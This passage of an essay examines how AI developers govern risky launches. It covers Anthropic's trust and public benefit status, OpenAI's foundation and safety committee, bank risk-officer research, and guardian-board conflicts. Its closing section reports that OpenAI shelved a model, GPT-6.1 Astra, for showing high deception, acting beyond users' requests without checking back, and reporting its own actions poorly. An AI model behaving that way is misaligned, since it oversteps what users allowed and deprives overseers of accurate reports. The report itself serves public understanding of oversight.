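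This may be better for a risk officer than the old arrangement, though by less than it first seems. Outside investors can no longer remove the Trust by themselves, but the founders include the chief executive whose decision the officer might be contesting, and many employees own ordinary shares whose price could rise or fall with a launch. These employees are the Harvard chapter's superstakeholders, although many joined because of the company's stated concern about AI risk. A vote among thousands of employees would also be slow and almost impossible to keep quiet, so starting one would not help a chief executive who wanted to launch next week.

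Once the founders leave and the Class F share goes, Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company, since nobody else would hold a comparable block of votes. Reuters reported that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. At many companies, such a board slows a hostile bidder, who can replace only about a third of the directors at each annual election. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission acquires the Trust's share. In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

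Some of the most important terms were still secret shortly before the listing. In early October 2026, loops reported, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate Voting Agreement to which the Trust is apparently a party. The trust agreement presumably governs how the Trust can be dissolved, and it may contain further rules on choosing trustees. The Voting Agreement might require the trustees to appoint particular kinds of director. Loops thought Anthropic might release both with the listing. An RSO can't safely rely on the trustees without knowing what they have already promised others.

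### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the charter's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A decision passes if the directors are informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Few launches would fail that test. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so members of the public can't, even if they are the people at risk. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys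 about 24,000 shares. An RSO paid in stock might well own that many and could in theory sue the board, but would probably lose.

Public benefit corporation status is more useful for protecting directors who want to go slowly. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run the company, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh other things. Anthropic's board could likewise accept the cost of a two-month delay without much fear of a lawsuit, as long as it had properly considered the matter.

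None of this requires the board to accept lower profits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit conflicts with profit, and there is little precedent for that. The listed public benefit corporations before Anthropic, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were much smaller.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies do this through a normal charter amendment. The board must propose the amendment and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. At Anthropic, the directors the Trust elects could refuse to propose it.

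### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at that point, but its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it carries no vote.

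The restructuring probably could not have gone ahead if the attorneys general of California and Delaware had objected. Both oversee charities, and a charity was giving up part of its claim on one of the world's most valuable companies. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection. Both documents set conditions on how the company would govern itself. OpenAI's safety committee is therefore backed by a promise to a government, unlike Anthropic's Trust.

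One condition requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and not shareholders' returns. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This duty is stricter than the one at Anthropic, whose directors may consider the $6 billion cost of the two-month delay in the earlier example.

A determined director could still find a way to vote for the launch. Someone first has to decide that a question is about safety, and a release date can look like a commercial matter. A director might also sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and so see the mission as a reason to hurry. Anthropic's policy requires its trustees to approve one version of that argument, while OpenAI's conditions don't stop directors from relying on it.

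The other main condition protects the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board. The committee can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework to raise a threshold, the committee could still refuse. It can also stop a specific launch without replacing any directors. On paper, this is the strongest veto at any of the leading American developers.

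It is less clear whether the committee could order the company to stop using a model internally. A company can do dangerous things with a model it hasn't released, such as using it to carry out AI research. The agreements refer only to halting the release of models, though the committee may also review development and demand safeguards there.

A more immediate problem is that three of the committee's four members were also directors of the company when the restructuring closed. They could approve a launch plan as company directors and then review its safety as members of the foundation's committee. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors receive. At closing, every other member of the foundation's board, including the chief executive, Sam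 Altman, was also a company director.

The attorneys general evidently saw the problem with this overlap. They gave the foundation until the end of October 2026, a year in all, to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's board. A second such director would give Kolter an ally on the foundation's board but wouldn't change who holds the majority. Members who attend both boards know far more about the company's plans than an outsider would, but they are poorly placed to resist a launch they have already endorsed.

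The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial reason not to restrain OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees own no part of Anthropic, but the foundation's ability to make grants depends on the value of its OpenAI shares. Its 26% stake would gain nearly $1.6 billion if the company's value rose by $6 billion. The foundation's directors wouldn't keep that money, but they can want it for good causes as much as an investor wants a profit.

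Staffing also constrains the committee. The conditions give the foundation access to OpenAI's research, technology and employees, which helps the committee's four part-time directors understand a frontier model but means they rely on the staff whose work they are reviewing. A bank examiner, by contrast, brings colleagues on a public payroll. If the committee can't commission its own tests, it will mostly learn about the dangers that OpenAI's employees have found and chosen to report. An internal risk officer or advisory group would then be an important source.

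The two attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance, so OpenAI can't abolish the committee quietly, and they could go to court if the company broke the agreements. A state's chief legal officer is also harder to ignore than a newspaper or a disappointed employee. But neither office has examiners inside the company. They protect the committee's existence and powers, but don't check whether it uses those powers well. If the committee approved a reckless launch after a brief discussion, it isn't obvious that either office would learn about it in time, or that OpenAI would have broken any condition.

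The two officials can also agree to change the terms. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask them for changes. Schelling found the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since someone can always approach the third party who holds it. But attorneys general would have to justify a concession in public, which makes them harder to persuade than OpenAI's own board.

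### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have published no charter or safety policy that gives an independent body the right to stop a model.

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and then spent years seeking a separate legal structure for it, because they believed a single corporation shouldn't control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, and DeepMind remains part of Google. Above DeepMind's internal councils is the board of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. An officer at DeepMind can take an objection up the hierarchy, but everyone who hears it answers to the same owners.

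At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls a majority of the votes, so he could replace any director who sided with a risk officer against him. Meta funds an independent Oversight Board that makes binding decisions about whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, but the board has no say over the release of AI models.

Meta protects its privacy compliance officers better than any AI developer protects its head of risk. In 2019 it settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Under the settlement, a committee of independent directors approves the officers, and only that committee, not the chief executive, can remove them. Meta accepted this because a regulator demanded it, but the clause is simple enough for any company to adopt.

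xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. Musk made no public announcement at the time, which suggests how little a company may have to explain when it has no trust, foundation or attorney general to consult.

### An officer without a vote

The risk officer holds none of the formal powers described here. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, and OpenAI's committee can halt a release. The officer can only ask them to act, while working for a chief executive who may want the opposite.

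Asking for a delay is easier at OpenAI in one respect, because a worried employee knows that a particular committee can stop a launch and that its chair has no seat on the company's board. At Anthropic, the RSO would have to decide whether to approach the two directors on the safety committee, all four directors the Trust elects, or the trustees themselves. The directors can order a delay, which the trustees can't, but they have to keep working with the chief executive afterwards. A dispute that lasts only a week may be over before a director has heard both sides and called a meeting.

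The board and the Trust receive Risk Reports only after the chief executive and the RSO have agreed. If the two disagree, no published rule entitles the RSO to a hearing, requires the directors to answer within a set time, or pauses the launch while they consider the matter. A short automatic pause would strengthen the RSO's position considerably, because without one the chief executive can launch before the directors decide.

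Anthropic could fix much of this without a regulator's help. Its charter could allow only the directors elected by the Trust to dismiss the RSO, much as Meta's settlement restricts who can dismiss its privacy officers. It could also require a launch to wait ten days if the RSO formally objects. The RSO would still have no vote, but the directors would have time to vote before the launch, and the chief executive could no longer end a dispute by replacing the RSO.

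## What studies of banks show about risk officers who report to the board

A risk officer's access to the directors matters only if it changes what the company does. Nobody can test yet whether it does at AI companies, which have had such officers for about three years and disclose almost nothing about their disagreements. Banks offer better evidence. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks largely decided for themselves whether to have a chief risk officer, what to pay that person and whom the officer reported to. The same housing collapse then hit all of these banks, so researchers could compare how they fared.

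### Measuring an officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of the American banking system's assets. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli built a yearly index out of six items:

- whether the company has an officer responsible for risk across the whole business;
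- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
- whether that committee meets more often than average.

They combined the items using principal component analysis, which sets the weights according to which items tend to rise and fall together. So they didn't have to decide how much a place among the top earners should count relative to an extra committee meeting.

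The study's main measure of danger was "tail risk", a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. In 2007 and 2008, tail risk was about 11% lower at a company whose index before the crisis was one standard deviation higher. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was 5% in comparisons between companies and 13% in comparisons of each company with itself in other years. Even a 13% reduction only lowers the average loss from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Companies with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

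Two of the six items concern pay. A company can easily give someone a title, but it seldom pays a lot to someone it means to ignore, so the risk officer's share of top executives' pay is a rough sign to outsiders of real authority. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, used a similar measure for subprime mortgage lenders. Ellul and Yerramilli report that the study found lower default rates on loans from lenders whose risk manager took a larger share of the top five executives' pay. But they call that executive the risk manager in one passage and the chief financial officer in another, so the finding may be weaker evidence about risk officers than it first seems.

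Pay is a noisy measure. Listed companies have to disclose it only for their five highest-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli found the risk officer among those five in only about a fifth of their observations, and for the rest they assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest. High pay can also reward something other than independence. Bank of America's risk officer, Bruce Thompson, received $11.4 million in 2010, more than any of the bank's other executives, according to Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011). The bank made him chief financial officer the following year. An officer hoping for such a promotion has a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive. At Anthropic the measure would be useless for now, because the current RSO is a co-founder whose shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

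Ellul and Yerramilli's index does not measure whom the risk officer reports to. When they added an item for whether the main management-level risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive, the results barely changed. They also separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with higher relative pay for the officer. This suggests that directors who know the business and meet often can make a difference, which is mildly encouraging for an officer who wants to appeal to the board. But when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over the longer period, neither pay nor oversight by itself was significantly linked to tail risk.

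### Careful banks may choose strong officers

A cautious bank might both lend carefully and hire a strong risk officer, in which case the officer may not have caused the careful lending. Economists call this self-selection. It can also hide a real effect, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. The index was higher at banks with big derivatives trading operations and at banks whose chief executives stood to earn more if the share price became more volatile. Partly for this reason, the raw correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was close to zero (−0.03), and they found the link only after adjusting for size and other differences. But banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and didn't strengthen them any more than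 other banks did. This suggests that a fixed culture shapes both the risks a bank takes and its risk officer's standing.

Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for a fixed culture, but not for a change in attitude to risk. A board that turns cautious might cut risky lending and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, since a change in one bank's attitude shouldn't determine what its peers do. A higher predicted index was still linked to lower risk. I am a little wary of this test, partly because a 1999 law that let banks expand into new businesses may have caused some of the increase in the index, and banks of similar size may have reacted to that law in other ways too.

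Ellul and Yerramilli concluded only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result. In a 2015 literature review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul still treated cause and effect as an open problem.

Share prices also don't reflect some kinds of harm right away. Wells Fargo had the highest pre-crisis score in the sample, and it came through 2008 better than most large banks. But in the same years its staff were opening the unauthorised accounts that later led to its growth cap, and this hurt customers long before it hurt the share price. An AI company's risk officer mainly has to prevent harm to outsiders, so the index may be a poor guide to who does that well.

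### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) provides the best-known evidence on reporting lines. They gathered 2006 governance data for 372 American banks and tracked the banks' shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 38% of its value. They knew the risk officer's reporting line for only 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones. The table gives their estimates for those 85, relative to banks with neither reporting line and adjusted for size, capital and other characteristics.

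| Risk officer reports to | Number of banks | Share return over the 18 months | Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 17 points lower |

A gap of about 50 percentage points in share returns is very large, but it rests on only 13 banks, so one or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of it. Before the crisis, a bank's head of risk, if it had one, usually reported to the finance director. If seniority helps, banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive should have done better than banks with that usual arrangement, but oddly, the six in this study did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive focused on growth neglects the officer's warnings, but a finance director could do the same.

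They could not correct for self-selection, and they acknowledged this. They did check whether banks that had suffered in 1998 explained the result, and the advantage of reporting to the board remained. Simply giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference. Banks with a risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. In their main estimates, about seven meetings a year cancelled the disadvantage, but the average committee met about four times.

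Judging banks by their share returns can also make a careful board look like a bad one. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and on some estimates did worse. They cite research on 296 financial firms in 30 countries, which found that those with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis. New capital makes a bank safer for its creditors at its shareholders' expense.

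The comparison is also hard to apply to current practice. After the crisis, the risk officers at the four largest American banks all reported to the chief executive, according to American Banker's *The Riskiest Careers in Financial Services, Finally Rewarded*, and the Federal Reserve's rule now also requires a reporting line to the board's risk committee. Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose risk officers reported to one or the other, so their data can't show whether adding a line to the board is enough to offset the chief executive's influence.

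### Why a risk officer might increase risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later did so much damage.

They offer two explanations, the first of which concerns what the officers wanted. Risk managers had gained influence by promising to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken, and derivatives looked like a good way to do it. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that the officers came to think a bank's margin for error didn't serve shareholders, and used derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit. This fits Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, in which many bank risk officers saw themselves as partners of the business, advising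 on strategy or helping to measure performance.

The other explanation is "organizational licensing". Once a bank has a senior risk officer, its trading desk managers may feel that someone else is handling the problem and police themselves less. Both could happen at an AI company. An officer might come to see the job as helping each model pass just under a capability threshold, and a product team that expects a safety review might do less checking itself.

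There are good reasons to doubt that the appointments caused the increase. A bank about to expand its derivatives business has an obvious reason to hire a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading did have stronger risk functions. Derivatives can also reduce risk, so larger holdings don't always mean more danger. Licensing is an inference about managers' thinking, which data on holdings can't confirm. The other evidence on derivatives is unsettled. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft reported less derivatives trading at banks with a high index, but in the 2012 version the link was no longer significant.

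The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed an officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli looked mostly at the officer's standing. An officer without much standing could reassure people without restraining anyone. By 2008 every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer or something similar, but only about a third had one among the five best-paid executives.

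### When the law required an officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, gave researchers a way around self-selection. The act and the rules that followed required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. When a bank added either one because the law required it, the change revealed little about what kind of bank it was.

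Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared 14 banks that had to create a committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell by about the same amount in both groups after the law. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion line and found no clear difference. The committees don't seem to be what made banks safer after 2010.

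Balasubramanyan and colleagues could compare only four banks that needed to appoint a risk officer with 19 that already had one. Share-price volatility at the four ended up higher relative to the 19, by about 23% of the typical level. This is weak support for Pernell and colleagues. Risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had an officer, so it had further to fall afterwards, and the difference disappeared when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009.

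We can learn little from their result about officers with real power, since a bank can satisfy a legal requirement by filling a post. The result does suggest that an AI company shouldn't get much credit for announcing that it has a risk officer. It is more useful to know what the officer can stop and who can fire them.

### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, until it dismissed him in late 2004. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board to slow down, and that the finance director had stopped him from having the warning properly minuted. The chief executive, James Crosby, gave the top risk job to a sales executive who, Moore said, had never worked as a risk manager.

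HBOS disputed this account. It hired its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate, and KPMG rejected Moore's claims. The regulator, on whose board Crosby sat, accepted that conclusion. In 2008 Lloyds TSB and the government rescued HBOS.

By his own account, Moore reached the directors and told them what he thought, as a reporting line is supposed to allow, but the chief executive could still remove him. His removal would hardly have changed the bank's score on an index like Ellul and Yerramilli's, because HBOS had a senior risk officer before and after. It isn't clear that keeping Moore would have saved the bank, because he had concentrated on its sales culture, and its largest losses came from corporate lending, much of it on property.

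Silicon Valley Bank had no risk officer between April 2022, when one stepped down, and January 2023, when her successor started. The bank collapsed two months later. While the post was empty, interest rates rose quickly and the bank removed hedges that would have protected it. Yet its board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, which would have earned the bank the top score on that part of the index. Frequent meetings can be a sign of good oversight or of a bank in trouble.

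The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure. Silicon Valley Bank had bought most of its long-dated bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a risk officer. Having one didn't guarantee good risk management in the earlier crisis either. In 2007, American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* noted that risk officers were gaining influence just as the industry seemed to have suffered a widespread failure of risk management. The eight-month gap is better evidence of how urgently the directors wanted someone in the job.

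### Companies with no bank supervisor

Supervisors examined every bank in these studies, so the researchers were comparing stronger and weaker risk officers who all had examiners behind them. Their estimates can't show what a strong officer achieves without them. If part of the officer's influence comes from the examiners, the benefit would be smaller at an AI company. It could also be larger, since an internal check might matter most where nobody else is checking. Ellul and Yerramilli argued that banks need strong risk officers because supervisors can't contain these risks by themselves. A smaller benefit seems more likely in a dispute over a launch, where the officer needs the chief executive to fear the consequences of an override.

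Keys and colleagues found that more heavily regulated subprime lenders made worse loans, and suggested that lightly regulated lenders had a reason to be careful because their funding was more fragile. Fragile funding gives a company a reason to avoid only those losses that fall on itself or its funders.

Investment banks are closer to AI companies' position. Before the crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the five largest independent ones, including Lehman Brothers, under a voluntary programme. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008 and said that voluntary regulation doesn't work. Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment firms, including Lehman, to their sample and still found lower tail risk at firms with a higher index. But the other 72 firms in the sample could account for that result, so it doesn't establish that the index predicts tail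 risk at the ten investment firms.

There is less research on risk officers outside finance, and it is about what happens when companies appoint one. Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2008) studied 120 announcements between 1992 and 2003 that a company had appointed a senior executive to oversee risk. On average, share prices hardly reacted. Among non-financial companies, the reaction was better at larger ones and at those with more volatile earnings, which suggests that investors saw some value in the role where there was more risk to manage. Pagach and Warr (2010) followed 106 financial and non-financial companies that had hired a chief risk officer and found little change in most measures of performance, though they warned that their tests might be too weak to detect a change. Neither study compared officers who reported to the board with officers who didn't.

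Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, had no prudential supervisor, but it did have a chief risk officer, Rick Buy, with a large staff. The board assigned Buy to help review the company's deals with partnerships run by its own finance director. After the collapse, a committee of directors concluded that these reviews had not been effective. Buy had a mandate from the board, but he was scrutinising a senior colleague's deals while working for a chief executive who wanted them done.

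## What happened when boards and independent directors used their powers

Independent directors can refuse a chief executive more easily than Enron's risk officer could, because they don't work for the chief executive and some of them can dismiss one. Directors like these have defied the owners or managers of a few companies that no regulator supervises, and the best-documented case is at an ice cream maker.

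### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's "social mission" to an independent board. Unilever couldn't remove nine of the eleven directors, who chose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, the board could block any use of the trademark that most of its members reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answered.

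Unilever and the directors kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would go against the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Its directors had concluded that selling ice cream in the West Bank conflicted with the brand's integrity. Unilever opposed the decision. The chief executive it had appointed added to the announcement a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors told NBC News that the statement didn't reflect their position. Israeli law bars companies that sell in some places under Israeli control from refusing to sell in others, so leaving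 the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, senators complained, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, by giving him ownership of the business and the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

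Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022, settled in December, and sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement. Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. The change removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026, six of the board's eight members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

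In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge held that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, and the two that survived in full concerned missed payments (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Independent directors' powers are much weaker if the directors can't go to court to enforce them. OpenAI's safety committee is better placed in this respect, because two attorneys general can sue to protect its powers.

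Fried and Reiter think, more generally, that guardians whom investors can't replace may do too much as well as too little. In the worst result, which they call "double trouble", the guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Fried discloses having worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. The company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period in July 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, and Business Insider attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The directors ended up further from their goal, largely because they controlled only part of the decision. They could refuse a licence, but Unilever could give the whole business to the licensee. A committee that can only stop a model's release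 has a similar weakness if management can still use the model internally.

The boycott may also have been a weak issue for the directors to fight over. Fried and Reiter argue that it fell outside the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and which the company's articles described as nonpartisan. An AI guardian that refuses a launch because of failed safety tests would be acting much closer to the centre of its mandate.

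### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Ben & Jerry's got its independent board by asking for one before it agreed to the sale, while DeepMind's founders asked for most of what they wanted afterwards. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never named the members. According to Olson's Wall Street Journal report, the founders then sought a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, but Google ended the talks.

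DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they sought a separation from Google, which owned the shares and paid the bills. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and a Google company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left the research and the computers behind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which made a separation even harder.

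In this case, Google had never agreed to create a guardian with real power, so there was none to override. The talks show how much depends on timing. A founder can insist on a veto while investors are still competing to invest, and Anthropic created its Trust before it became dependent on public shareholders. A risk officer who joins an established company has to work with whatever safeguards its founders obtained.

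### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more power than the directors of Ben & Jerry's. In 2023 they ran the nonprofit that controlled the operating company, and they had no duty to act in investors' interests. OpenAI had told investors in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the operating company and had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest.

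The directors stood by their decision at first. When Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that their duty could not be to let the company die, one replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November they replaced their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

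On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Every director except Adam D'Angelo stepped down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had complete formal authority but very little real authority. They could appoint a chief executive but couldn't make employees work for that person. They also hadn't given employees a specific reason for Altman's dismissal that they could weigh against their loyalty to him or the value of their shares.

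It isn't clear how far concerns about safety led the directors to dismiss Altman. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the motive, but they allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. The episode is better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about delaying a product, because the directors were not refusing a particular launch on the basis of test results.

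### Do guardians backfire when investors can't remove them?

Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" to describe companies with outside investors where guardians have a mission sharply at odds with profit and investors cannot remove them. They count only two cases, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both had a public crisis. OpenAI's directors wanted a safer company, but the crisis ended with Altman in charge and new directors in most of their seats. Sutskever and Murati later left to found competing companies.

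Two cases can't establish much. The arrangement lasted 21 years at Ben & Jerry's before the crisis and about four at OpenAI after investors arrived, or two crises in roughly 25 company-years. Fried and Reiter don't compare that rate with the rate at similar companies with ordinary boards. OpenAI's investors recovered quickly, judging by the February 2024 share sale. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024, months after the crisis, possibly for other reasons. OpenAI also formed its Safety and Security Committee that year, so it's hard to tell whether the crisis made the company less safe overall.

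A deeper problem is that neither group of guardians was secure. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced out most of the directors in five days without a shareholder vote. Magnum changed the bylaws to remove Ben & Jerry's directors. Fried and Reiter reply that the directors are challenging Magnum's move in court, and that everyone had treated them as irremovable for more than four years. That is a fair point about Unilever's losses, but the missions suffered largely because the guardians lost, so the cases could equally support giving guardians more control over how a company carries out their decisions.

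Fried and Reiter prefer a "kill switch" like the one Anthropic's investors held before the listing. Fried expects guardians to back off when investors strongly dislike a plan, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. This would protect investors, but it would help a risk officer least when a delay was most expensive, because investors would object most strongly then. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

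### Delays that nobody announced

OpenAI's safety committee has used a smaller power more quietly. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Six months later Kolter had to answer questions under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins.

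Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. A coalition of OpenAI's critics, Not For Private Gain (2026), quoted the testimony and called it encouraging, but noted that nobody had explained when or why the committee used its powers.

The informal delays may be the more useful precedent for a risk officer. If a launch has to wait for the committee's review, the committee can delay it by asking for more data, without refusing approval. This spares management a public defeat and doesn't require the committee to prove that the model is dangerous. An officer who knows where testing was limited could suggest what data to request.

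But Kolter's testimony helped OpenAI's defence, and he didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. Delays of only a few days would be weak evidence that management would accept a two-month delay while a competitor was releasing a better model.

The public learned about these delays only because of a lawsuit. The same is true of the Waterbury plant. Fried and Reiter's account of it comes from the complaint that the Ben & Jerry's directors filed in 2022. Neither side has much reason to publicise a guardian's quiet win, whereas a board's dismissal of its chief executive is widely reported. If guardians won twenty quiet disputes for every public collapse, and outsiders heard about one quiet win in ten, outsiders would see two successes and one failure. They might conclude that guardians fail a third of the time, when the true figure is about 5%. The bias could also run the other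 way, because outsiders don't hear about committees that quietly give in either.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond users' requests without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

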